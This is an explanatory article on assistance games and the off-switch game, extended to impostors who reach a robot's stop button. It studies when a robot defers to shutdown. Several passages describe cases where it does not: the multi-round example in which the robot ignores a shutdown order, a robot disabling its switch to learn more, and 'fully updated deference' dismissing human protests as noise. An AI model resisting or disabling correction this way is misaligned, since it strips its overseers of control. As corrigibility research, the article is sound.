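# Assistance games and off-switch models when the human in charge may be the wrong person

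## What an assistance game is and where the human enters it

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing exactly what that person wants. It has two players, a human and a robot (which may be any software that acts for someone), who both try to maximize a single score that measures what the human cares about. Only the human knows how the score works, and the robot has to learn it by watching the human. An off-switch game is an assistance game with a single round, in which the robot acts, switches itself off, or waits and lets the human decide.

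In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced assistance games and the off-switch model in 2016 to address this concern. In an assistance game, the robot is uncertain what purpose it should pursue, so it has a reason to keep learning about that purpose and, under some conditions, to let a human stop it.

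The human in these models is a player called H. The equations specify what H wants and how H chooses, but not who H is or why the robot should work for H rather than for someone else. This hardly matters in a laboratory, but a deployed robot may take orders from a burglar, a former employee, or one of two people who both claim to own it. Some of the best-known results about assistance then no longer hold, or they hold but benefit the wrong person.

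### Rewards, and how to infer them from behaviour

Assistance games come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a designer describes a task with a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation. The usual framework is the Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward, so the designer doesn't have to specify the behaviour.

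The designer does have to get the numbers right. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again, repeatedly. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use this textbook example in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to show how reasonable a wrong reward function can look.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out ways to do this when the observed behaviour is optimal. *Learning from humans*, an introduction for general readers in The Gradient, uses the example of a self-driving car. An algorithm works out from records of human driving how much weight to put on each feature of the situation, and ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy. The approach is appealing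 because, in Ng and Russell's words, the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

Many versions of the method are Bayesian. The program starts with a belief about the person's preferences, which the letter θ (theta) labels, and with a behaviour model, which gives the probability that a person with preferences θ would take a particular action. After each action it updates:

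new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability that a person with preferences θ would act this way

Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to its user preferring coffee or tea, and assumes that people pick their favourite nine times out of ten. If it sees her pick coffee once, the probability it assigns to her preferring coffee rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify two flaws in inverse reinforcement learning as a way to build a helpful robot. The first is that, if the method is applied literally, the robot adopts the human's reward function as its own, so a robot that watches people reach for coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's first author, said on AXRP, a podcast about existential risk from AI, that a robot that learned from someone's morning routine in this way would wash its own face. This flaw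 is easy to fix: the robot should always aim to maximize the human's reward, and what it learns should only make it better at doing so.

The other, more fundamental flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as efficiently as possible, as though no robot were there. But people who know a machine is learning from them explain things, or show it where the spare coffee is.

### The game itself

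Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the human a player. They defined cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, as a game between "a human or principal", H, and a robot. The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, transition probabilities that depend on both players' actions, a discount factor, and a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and θ. A random draw fixes the initial state and θ. H sees θ and the robot does not, though both know the probabilities behind the draw. In each round, both players see the state and act, then see each other's action and receive the same reward.

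Two-player games with hidden information are usually very hard to solve, but a CIRL game is easier because only θ is hidden. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any CIRL game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. That belief is a probability distribution over what H wants, and the game contains no distribution over who H is.

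Strictly speaking, CIRL is the simplest base case of an assistance game, as Hadfield-Menell explains on AXRP, though writers often use the two terms interchangeably. He adds that the game people are actually in with advanced AI has "multiple people, non-stationary rewards, partial information up the wazoo".

The word "principal" comes from economics, where it means someone, typically an employer, on whose behalf another person acts. Economists worry that the employee has desires of his own. In a CIRL game, the robot's payoff is H's payoff, so it has no separate desires and differs from its principal only in the information it lacks.

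*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) is a forerunner of the assistance game. It models an assistant that sees everything a person does but not her goal, such as which dish she is cooking or which folder she is looking for. The assistants substantially reduced people's effort in two game-like environments and in a real folder-navigation task. But the model treats the person as part of the environment, with fixed habits that do not respond to the assistant, so she never has a reason to teach it anything. Fern and colleagues expected to deploy the assistant among "initially unknown agents", but only these people's habits and goals are unknown. The model assumes that whoever is using the assistant is the person to help.

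*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with proven guarantees for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. If both sides follow them, the average score ends up at least about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have scored. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. The human's preferences may change from round to round, but the human is still, by definition, the one to assist.

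### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate their game with office supplies. H makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then works alone, making either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to H and a staple 1 − θ, so a batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q. Before H acts, every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

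Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot does best to act as if θ were equal to the average of its belief about θ. Ninety paperclips are worth 90θ, ninety staples are worth 90(1 − θ), and the mixed batch is worth 50 whatever θ is. The robot therefore makes only paperclips if its average is above 5/9, only staples if it is below 4/9, and the mixture in between.

Suppose H likes staples very slightly better, with θ = 0.49. If she does what is best on her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects people to behave like this learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ drops to 0.25, and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

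In the optimal equilibrium, H makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Someone acting purely for the immediate reward would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The limits are the points where 51, the total value of the two mixed choices, equals 92θ or 92(1 − θ), the total for making a single kind. H's own two items are a tiny part of that total. They matter almost entirely because the robot uses them to choose its whole batch, so whoever makes them decides what the robot will make.

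How much the robot learns from a message also depends on what it assumes about the sender. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a robot that helps a person build one of two block shapes. At one point, the next block for the first shape can go on top or at the side, while the next block for the second must go at the side. Suppose the person wants the second shape, and the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the first. If the robot assumes that she builds as though she were alone, it completes the wrong shape whatever she does. If it assumes that she is trying to tell it something, it can reason that a person who wanted the first shape would have used the top, so a single block at the side shows that she wants the second. In the class of games the paper covers, whoever acts as the human can steer a robot that makes this second assumption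 to any of the possible goals, however wrong its first guess was.

### Three jobs for one letter

H does three jobs at once in these models, and it helps to take them apart.

One role is to be the principal, the person whose reward counts and whose interests the machine should serve. In his dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) says that the principal may be the user, the system designer or the company on whose behalf the machine acts. These parties do not always want the same thing.

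H is also the person whose actions the robot treats as evidence. The same θ appears in both the reward function and the behaviour model, so the person the robot watches must also be the person it serves. Plain inverse reinforcement learning doesn't require this. A carmaker could learn a reward function from hired test drivers and use it to drive its customers around. The observed person is usually called the "expert" or "demonstrator", and Hadfield-Menell writes in his dissertation that in his application this actor is the principal.

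The human's remaining job is to be able to stop the machine. This is central to a companion paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), in which H can press the robot's off switch and the robot can disable it. The robot treats a press as a sign that its plan was bad for H, and any reason it may have to leave the switch working depends on that interpretation. The paper contrasts H's press with a bolt of lightning that happens to cut the power, which reveals nothing about what H wants. A burglar's press, unlike the lightning, is deliberate and informative, but it reveals what suits the burglar rather than what H wants.

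*The Off-Switch Game* comes closest to this problem with its example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible because toddlers lack the competence to judge what is good for them, whereas the burglar may judge extremely well.

So the models assume that one person, in the position marked H, does all three jobs and is the right person to do them. I will call this position the human role. The rightful principal is the person who ought to be the principal by whatever outside standard applies, such as ownership, appointment or law. The models contain no such standard.

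### One robot, several people

Ruth bought and lives with a home robot that makes coffee, orders the groceries, answers the door and has a red stop button on its back. On an ordinary morning there is no puzzle, because the robot aims at Ruth's good, it treats her requests as evidence of what that is, and she can reach the button.

While Ruth is at work, Colin, a former lodger who never gave back his key, lets himself in and starts giving orders. Colin is an impostor, someone who fills the human role without being the rightful principal. An impostor need not be disguised or malicious; a plumber who asks the robot for a sandwich is one too. Colin is now also the person at the switch, meaning whoever can approve the robot's action or turn it off at a given moment. Ruth's reward is still the one that ought to count, but the robot estimates a single θ from whatever the person in front of it does,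 so it learns and serves Colin's preferences. Even the model of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, in which preferences may change every round, can only represent his arrival as a change in Ruth's preferences.

How much harm this does depends on what Colin wants. He may want the house warm and the milk fresh, as Ruth does. An opposed impostor, by contrast, always chooses what is worst for the rightful principal. He agrees if the robot asks whether to throw away Ruth's medicine, and refuses if it asks whether to let the doctor in. Few real intruders are so thorough, but this is the worst case. An opposed impostor also brings back the conflict of interest that CIRL removed by giving both players the same payoff, this time on the human side of the game.

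In another version of the story, the robot came with the house of Ruth's late mother, and Ruth and her brother Tom each claim the house under a different will. Both give the robot orders and both can reach the button. Ruth and Tom are candidate principals, people who may each be the rightful principal. Games with several humans usually pose a different problem, which is how to weigh the wishes of people who all count. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, which leaves machines with several principals to future work, mentions a home robot whose users disagree about the thermostat. Each of those users has some claim on the robot, whereas either Ruth or Tom may have none.

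## Why an uncertain robot lets itself be switched off

Ruth's robot could throw out a stack of old papers in her hall. She might be glad to have the space, or the stack might contain her tax records. The off-switch game models decisions like this one. Its main result is that a robot that aims at Ruth's good but is unsure what that is does best by telling her its plan and leaving her able to switch it off.

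### Three moves and one number

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, the robot moves first. It can act, perhaps after disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also announce its plan and wait for the human, H, to allow it or press the switch.

Let U be what the action is worth to H. Acting yields U, switching off yields 0, and waiting yields U if H allows the action and 0 if she presses the off switch. As in any assistance game, only H knows the shared payoff, so the robot has only a probability distribution over U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people cannot write down their own utility function correctly, so the robot remains somewhat uncertain no matter how much Ruth has explained.

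The model describes H by a policy π(U), the probability that she lets an action worth U go ahead. If E stands for the average over the robot's belief, waiting is worth E[π(U)·U]. A robot that does not ask will act if the average of U is positive and switch itself off if it is negative, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

If H is rational, she presses exactly when U is below zero, so waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. In every case this is at least as good as either acting or switching off, so Δ cannot be negative. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, Δ is strictly positive. This is the paper's first theorem, and it holds even for a robot that is nearly certain the papers are rubbish.

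Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the theorem to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value. A walker who checks the forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella can't expect to do worse, because he can ignore it. In the same way, the robot learns from Ruth's choice whether U is above or below zero. Unlike the walker, however, a robot that waits gives up the decision. This makes no difference if Ruth is rational, since the robot would have followed her choice anyway, but if the person is less reliable, waiting can be worse than not asking at all.

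Suppose the robot's belief about U is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 2. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. There is a 31 per cent chance that throwing out the papers does harm, and the harm in those cases averages 1.28. A rational Ruth stops the robot in exactly those cases, so waiting is worth 0.31 × 1.28, or about 0.40, more than acting at once, for a total of 1.40.

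The incentive shrinks quickly as the robot becomes surer. With the same mean, Δ drops from 0.40 to 0.08 when σ is 1, and to 0.004 when σ is 0.5. A higher mean has a similar effect: with σ = 2 and μ = 3, Δ is only 0.06. Δ never goes below zero, but a confident robot gains so little from waiting that a small drawback to waiting, or a small doubt about Ruth's judgement, can outweigh the gain.

### What the press has to depend on

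If lightning, instead of Ruth, cut the robot's power 31 per cent of the time, as often as she would have pressed the switch, waiting would be worth 0.69. That is less than the 1 the robot gets by acting, because lightning is as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one.

The same holds for any switch that works by chance. If the action goes ahead with a fixed probability p, whatever U is, then waiting is worth p·E[U], which never exceeds max(E[U], 0). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot must not treat the human as an ordinary part of its environment. The robot's reason to leave the switch alone comes entirely from the link between the press and U.

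A person can also show an agent what she wants without pressing a button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) considers a person who asks an agent to shut down before it has decided whether to tamper with its switch. Her request is a credible signal of what she wants. An agent that cares about her preferences, and knows that ignoring such a request could be catastrophic, will often come to prefer shutting down.

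In the formula for Δ, U is the action's value to the principal, and the person at the switch appears only as π, a rule connecting presses to U. The formula does not require that person to be the principal. Ruth's neighbour could press for her if he knew her wishes, and her own press would give the robot no information about U if she fell against the button. An impostor's press helps her only to the extent that his wishes agree with hers.

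The robot also has to be right about π. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, point out that the off-switch game is not much of a game, since only the robot makes decisions. The robot evaluates waiting using a probability model of the human, so it waits if that model describes a reliable human, regardless of who is actually there.

### Humans who make mistakes

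The toddler in the self-driving car is an extreme case of an unreliable H. The car is nearly certain what it should do, and the child could hardly recognize a fault in its driving, let alone respond sensibly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the person's capacity to reason about the decision.

To cover such cases they introduce a noisily rational human, who usually picks the better option and errs more often when little is at stake:

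π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The parameter β sets how noisy she is. At β = 1, H allows an action worth 2 about 88 per cent of the time, one worth 0.1 about 52 per cent of the time, and one worth −3 about 5 per cent of the time. At β = 0 she is always right, and as β grows without limit her choice becomes a coin toss. The robot's belief about the papers (μ = 1, σ = 2) gives these results:

| Ruth's noise, β | Value of waiting | Incentive Δ | Best move |
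|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always right) | 1.40 | 0.40 | wait |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.21 | wait |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | wait or act |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.13 | act |
| unlimited (coin toss) | 0.50 | −0.50 | act |

For Gaussian beliefs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the incentive into a gain and a loss:

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(correction)

A correction is any case in which H overrules the robot's best guess. |μ| · Pr(correction) is what the robot would lose if those corrections were random, as with lightning. π′ is the slope of H's policy, meaning how much more likely she is to allow the action when it is worth slightly more to her. The average slope multiplied by the variance σ² is what the robot gains from her judgement. With β = 1, the gain is 0.56 and the loss is 0.35, which leaves the 0.21 in the table. Lightning has a slope of zero, so only the loss remains.

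Waiting can therefore be best only if the average slope is positive. If the person is on average more likely to stop the robot when the action is better for Ruth, both terms count against waiting, however uncertain the robot is.

Agrawal and colleagues turned the formula into an exact threshold. If the belief is Gaussian and H is noisily rational, the robot defers if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

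Their proof starts with positive μ, where the robot's alternative to waiting is to act. Δ is then the average of −U/(1 + e^(U/β)), which is −U times the probability that H presses the switch. The fraction 1/(1 + e^(U/β)) equals e^(−U/2β) divided by (e^(U/2β) + e^(−U/2β)). Multiplying a bell curve by e^(−U/2β) gives a rescaled bell curve of the same width, with its centre moved from μ to μ − σ²/(2β). Up to a positive factor, Δ is therefore minus the average of U/(e^(U/2β) + e^(−U/2β)) over this new curve. That function is positive for positive U and takes opposite values at U and −U, so its average has the same sign as the curve's centre. Hence Δ is positive exactly when μ is below σ²/(2β). A symmetry argument covers negative μ, where the robot's alternative is to switch itself off.

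In Ruth's hall, the threshold σ²/(2β) is 2 when β is 1 and 0.67 when β is 3, so a robot with a mean estimate of 1 should defer in the first case but not in the second. Suppose the car believes that driving on is worth 3 to the toddler, with σ = 0.5, and sets β at 2 for the child. The threshold is then about 0.06, far below 3, so the car should keep driving.

### Irrationality as a second utility function

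The threshold depends on a bell-shaped belief and one particular kind of noise. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) wanted a result without either assumption. They also objected that game theory deals with rational players, which a noisy H is not. They therefore made H perfectly rational but left it uncertain what she wants. With probability p she maximizes U, and otherwise she maximizes −U. When there are only two options, choosing the worse one is the same as maximizing −U, so this covers every way of being wrong.

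The robot's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when it is good, its average value when it is bad, and the chance that H decides correctly in each of those situations. For Ruth's papers, suppose she decides correctly with probability p in both. Her correct decisions to allow the action add 1.40p to the expected value, and her mistaken ones subtract 0.40(1 − p). Acting without consulting her has an expected value of 1, so the robot does better by consulting her only if p is above about 0.78. If she is right three times in four, it does better by acting without her.

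This result is exact only if the chance of a mistake does not vary with the size of U, because the five numbers do not capture how mistakes relate to stakes. Wängberg and colleagues therefore overstate it when they present it as a complete answer for any belief and any human policy that depends on U. For example, a noisily rational Ruth with β = 1 decides correctly on 82 per cent of good plans and 74 per cent of bad ones. The formula puts the value of waiting at 1.04, but the true value is 1.21, because most of her mistakes concern plans with little at stake.

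Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, call a human who minimizes her own utility unrealistic. She is unrealistic psychologically, but the assumption is harmless as a modeling device. It also makes clear, as noisy rationality does not, that whenever H errs, the robot is in effect playing a zero-sum game against her, and its calculation is the same whether she is confused or hostile.

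*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the decision further, to whether the robot should trust its own belief or trust the human to be rational. If the action's possible benefit and harm are equal in size, say U is +1 or −1, the robot should wait exactly when H is more likely to be right than its own best guess.

### Robots that are sure of themselves

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when the robot has no doubt about U, waiting is optimal only if H is perfectly rational, and even then the robot gains nothing by it. Benavoli and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a richer model, where the robot first learns H's utility from comparisons she makes between options. In their 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that kept only a single best estimate of her utility, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred.

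A robot that is certain of its goal can still have reason to accept oversight. It may know exactly what Ruth wants and still expect her to catch it picking up the wrong stack. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) therefore sets the boundary at agents that see no corrective value in human intervention, either as evidence about the goal or as a check on their own errors. Such an agent sees only a downside in any chance that someone will step in. Clark accepts that deferring is the better choice for agents that are uncertain about their objective, provided that their uncertainty is well calibrated and the human's decisions are rational enough to be informative.

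A robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants, so designers should not simply make it as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows how preferences vary among customers, and each customer gives the robot a noisy indication of her own U. If the robot treats that indication as noisier than it is, it has more incentive to wait but is less useful, and the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. Only the customer's preferences are unknown in this exercise, and whoever receives the robot counts as the customer.

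### Longer games, costly questions and more robots

Researchers call a robot corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The theorem shows that a robot is corrigible when the human is rational, the game lasts one round, and asking the human carries no penalty. The result depends on each of these conditions.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible jobs, clearing the papers and clearing the shed. It holds the same belief about each (μ = 1, σ = 2 per round) and can learn nothing about one from the other. It proposes the papers, and Ruth presses the switch. In a one-round game it would stop. But 99 rounds remain, and the robot has learned only that the papers should stay. It can ask about the shed next and, if she agrees, clear it in every remaining round, for an expected value of about 99 × 1.40, or 138. Shutting down is worth 0. So the best policy is to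 leave the papers alone and ignore the order to shut down.

A small change to the rules fixes this by letting Ruth also answer "not that, but stay on". A rational Ruth will then press the off switch only when nothing the robot could do would be better than switching it off, so the robot does best to shut down when told. But this relies on her knowing what else the robot could do and judging all of it correctly.

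Deference gets harder to sustain as plans get longer. A person can judge a single step fairly well but will make more mistakes about a forty-step plan, which has the same effect as raising β. In the papers' example, going from β = 1 to β = 3 was enough to end deference. The robot could ask about each step separately, but it would then have to ask forty questions.

Questions take up Ruth's time. If each one reduces her payoff by c, the robot should ask only when Δ is greater than c. When c is 0.1, it asks about the papers if σ is 2, because Δ is 0.40, and goes ahead without asking if σ is 1, because Δ is 0.08. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, if communication carries any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. They conclude that a person who values her supervisory role should not attach a penalty to the messages she sends the robot.

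The owner of a household robot does not want it to ask permission before rinsing each plate. The off-switch game has only one move for acting without asking, which covers both rinsing a plate and disabling the switch. In the examples with the shed and the costly questions, the robot moves on to another proposal or skips a minor question, but it does not carry out a plan that Ruth has just rejected. So even where strict corrigibility fails, people can keep much of the protection it provides, as long as the robot's uncertainty is about right.

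Over time, though, the robot's uncertainty shrinks. With μ = 1 and β = 1, the threshold implies that it stops deferring once σ falls below about 1.41. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of fully updated deference: a robot that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to listen to them. Ruth loses little if the robot has learned her preferences correctly, but if errors in its model have made it confidently wrong, it will dismiss her protests as noise. Suppose it is certain that clearing the papers is worth 3 to her, and that β is 1. It then expects her to press the switch by mistake about 5 per cent of the time, and under its model any press must be a mistake.

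*The Oversight Game* (2025) gives the robot a different reason to defer. At each step of a longer task, the robot either acts or asks, and it learns from rewards when asking is the better choice. The off-switch game is the special case with a single step. Deference in this model depends on the rewards being right rather than on uncertainty about what the human wants, so it need not fade as the robot learns her preferences.

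Adding more robots can also make a robot stop deferring. Agrawal and colleagues study two robots that share one payoff. If the value of both acting is the sum of the values of each acting alone, robots that would defer separately also defer together. If the values don't add up this way, they may not, because when one robot is going to act, the other's decision depends on how much value its own action would add. Its belief about that added value can fall outside the threshold for deferring even if its belief about the value of acting alone falls inside.

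Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw several of these gaps. They left repeated decisions, errors in the robot's model, and the addition of a second human to future work. They also warned that the press is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot that could learn about U in another way might have reason to disable the switch, find out what it needed, and then decide for itself. They suggested looking for robot policies that work well across a whole class of human policies, so that the robot's behaviour would not depend on a single assumption about how the person at the switch decides.

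## When the person at the switch may be an impostor

Colin, the former lodger who kept his key, is standing in Ruth's hall when the robot announces that it is about to throw out the stack of papers. He can allow it or press the button, just as she could. The off-switch game can model him without any changes, because its formula for Δ needs only π, the probability that an action worth U to Ruth goes ahead, and π can be defined for anyone at the button. The calculations below for Ruth and Colin are not published results, but they start from the game's definitions.

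### Ruth or Colin

Let q be the probability that the person at the switch is Ruth, the rightful principal. Otherwise it is Colin. Assume for now that his being there has nothing to do with what the papers are worth. The human policy is then a mixture:

π(U) = q · (Ruth's policy) + (1 − q) · (Colin's policy)

Suppose Ruth is rational and Colin is an opposed impostor, who always chooses what is worst for her. Let A = E[max(U, 0)], the average value if only good plans go ahead, and B = E[min(U, 0)], the average value if only bad ones do. For the papers (μ = 1, σ = 2), A is 1.40 and B is −0.40. Asking Ruth is worth A and asking Colin is worth B, so:

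value of waiting = qA + (1 − q)B

If μ is positive, the robot's alternative is to act, which is worth μ, or A + B. Waiting is at least as good when qA + (1 − q)B ≥ A + B, which simplifies to q(A − B) ≥ A. Here A − B is the average size of U, written E|U|, and A is half of E|U| + μ. If μ is negative, the alternative is switching off, worth 0, and the same steps give q(A − B) ≥ −B, where −B is half of E|U| + |μ|. Both cases lead to one threshold, above which the robot should wait:

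q* = (1 + |μ| / E|U|) / 2

For bell-shaped beliefs it takes these values:

| Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Average size of U | Threshold q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.65 | 0.65 |
| 1 (the papers) | 2 | 1.79 | 0.78 |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of μ to σ, which is why the papers have the same one as the second row. A robot that strongly favours a plan needs to be nearly certain that it is talking to Ruth before it asks, because asking Colin about a good plan would lose more than asking Ruth would gain.

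The threshold never falls below one half. Even a robot that knows almost nothing about Ruth's wishes gains nothing by deferring to someone who is more likely than not an opposed impostor. With a noisily rational Ruth, by contrast, enough uncertainty always makes waiting worthwhile. This follows from the split of Δ into a gain and a loss. Ruth's policy slopes upwards in U and Colin's slopes downwards by the same amount, so the average slope of the mixture is 2q − 1 times hers. When q is 0.9, the gain is 0.56 and the loss 0.35, and the incentive to wait drops from 0.40 to 0.22. When q is below one half, the slope is negative and both terms count against waiting.

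The threshold also means that, for a plan it favours, the robot should wait exactly when a press of the button would change its mind. If the robot is sure that Ruth is there, a press lowers its estimate of the plan from 1 to −1.28. If q is 0.9, the estimate drops to −0.62. If q is 0.7, it drops only to 0.33, so the robot would still think the plan good on balance.

Below the threshold, the robot in this example throws out the papers without asking. If the person in the hall is actually Ruth, she loses the chance to switch the robot off because it took her for Colin. A designer could forbid the robot to act without approval, so that it can only ask and wait, or switch itself off. The expected value of waiting then has to exceed 0 instead of 1, which lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.22. The robot asks when the probability is above 0.22, and otherwise shuts down and leaves the papers where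 they are.

### The same error rate from a friend and an enemy

The formula qA + (1 − q)B has the same form as the one Wängberg and colleagues use for a human who makes mistakes, which is why Ruth's papers gave 0.78 there too. They treat mistakes as the choices of someone who maximizes −U, which exactly describes an opposed impostor.

A robot that knows only how often the person at the switch answers correctly can't tell a noisy Ruth (β = 1) from a perfectly rational Ruth whom Colin replaces one time in five. The answer is right about 80 per cent of the time in both cases, but waiting is worth 1.21 with the noisy Ruth and only 1.04 when Colin may have replaced her, because Colin gets important plans wrong as often as trivial ones.

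The two doubts also add up. If Ruth is noisy with β = 1, the robot waits only if q is at least 0.87. With β = 2, waiting is worth no more than acting even if Ruth is certain to be at the switch, so any chance that Colin is there makes acting better.

Clark reports Ryan Carey's point that a robot with a wrong prior about the human's rationality or values can resist correction even inside a CIRL game. A wrong q can also make a robot resist correction, and in the papers' case too much suspicion loses more than too much trust. If the robot believes that q is 0.99 when it is 0.7, it waits and gets 0.86 where acting would have given 1. If it believes that q is 0.7 when it is 0.99, it acts and gets 1 where waiting would have given 1.38.

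### Impostors with other habits

Few intruders would study Ruth's interests in order to damage them. Someone might press the button every time because the noise annoys him, or wave everything through because he doesn't care, or answer at random. For a plan the robot favours, Ruth's answer adds 0.40 to what the robot would achieve alone. An impostor's answer subtracts μ − V, where V is the value of waiting when he is the one who replies. Waiting pays when Ruth's contribution, weighted by q, outweighs his, weighted by 1 − q. For the papers, and for a plan that the robot dislikes to the same degree, that gives:

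| Who the impostor is | Value of his answer, V (μ = 1) | q needed when μ = 1 | q needed when μ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | −0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Always stops the robot | 0 | 0.72 | any above zero |
| Chooses at random | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Always approves | 1 | any above zero | 0.72 |

An impostor who approves everything does no harm when the robot favours the plan, since he lets it do what it would have done anyway, and asking still helps if Ruth is there instead. Similarly, an impostor who always presses the button does no harm when the robot was going to switch itself off. Each does harm when he pushes the robot away from its own best guess. The random and opposed impostors each do as much harm when the robot favours the plan as when it favours switching off. Agrawal and colleagues prove a lemma that explains this. The incentive to wait is the same for a belief and its mirror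 image whenever the person's chances of allowing an action worth U and one worth −U add up to 1. Mixing Ruth with an opposed or random impostor preserves that property, but mixing her with someone who gives the same answer to everything does not.

Real impostors usually want something for themselves. Suppose that Colin's gain from a plan also follows a bell curve centred on zero, and that he allows the plan whenever he would gain. The value of q that the robot needs before it should ask him then depends on the correlation between his gain and Ruth's. With no correlation, his answers are as good as random and q must be at least 0.56. A correlation of 0.3 lowers this threshold to 0.40, and a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 0.69. If the correlation is above about 0.63, as with a harmless intruder who also wants the house warm and the milk fresh, the robot does better to ask Colin than to act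 alone, even when it knows who he is.

A designer who doesn't know which of these people might turn up can use the opposed impostor's threshold, q*, for all of them. Whatever rule an impostor follows, his answer to a plan worth U cannot yield less than min(U, 0), so waiting is worth at least qA + (1 − q)B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested looking for robot policies that are robust to a class of human policies, and waiting whenever q exceeds q* is one. This guarantee holds only if the impostor's arrival does not depend on U.

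### Attackers who choose their moment

Colin may know what is in the stack. If getting into the house takes trouble, he will save his visits for the days when the robot's question matters. Ruth loses |U| when he answers instead of her. Suppose he comes only when |U| is above 2, which happens in about 38 per cent of cases. The average damage per visit is then 3.2 instead of 1.8. The robot can tolerate him in 12 per cent of all decisions, compared with 22 per cent if he came at random, and the threshold for q rises from 0.78 to 0.88. A robot that applies the average rate at which strangers answer its questions to every decision will be too trusting in the cases that attract them.

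Colin's visits may also depend on what the robot does. If it never asks, he has no reason to come. Its records will then show only Ruth at the switch, which looks like evidence that asking is safe, but once it starts asking, he comes back. Suppose that Colin can always get in, that each visit lowers his payoff by 0.5 in the same units, that he doesn't know U beforehand, and that he gains whatever Ruth loses. If the robot always asks, a visit gains him 1.79 before subtracting the 0.5, so he comes every day. If it never asks, he stays at home. In the only stable outcome, both choose at random. He comes 22 per cent of the time, which leaves the robot indifferent between asking and acting, and the robot asks 28 per cent of the time, which leaves him indifferent between coming and staying away.

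Ruth's average payoff in this equilibrium is 1, the same as if the robot never asked anybody, so the attacks cancel the entire benefit of the off switch. If the robot can commit to asking slightly less than 28 per cent of the time, Colin has no reason to come, and she gets about 1.11. With a lock that raises the cost of a visit above 1.79, he stays away even if the robot always asks, and she gets the full 1.40.

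The off-switch game does not let a robot do the reverse of what a person says. If it did, reversing the orders of an impostor known to be opposed would be worth 1.40, as much as obeying Ruth, because someone who is always wrong is as informative as someone who is always right. But this would work only until Colin noticed. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, includes a version of this contest. An agent has to guess which of two boxes holds a reward, which a friend, a foe or chance has placed there. The friend and the foe both predict the agent's next choice from its earlier ones. With the friend, the agent should pick one box and stick to it so that the friend can easily predict its choice. Against the foe, it has to choose at random, because he will exploit any habit.

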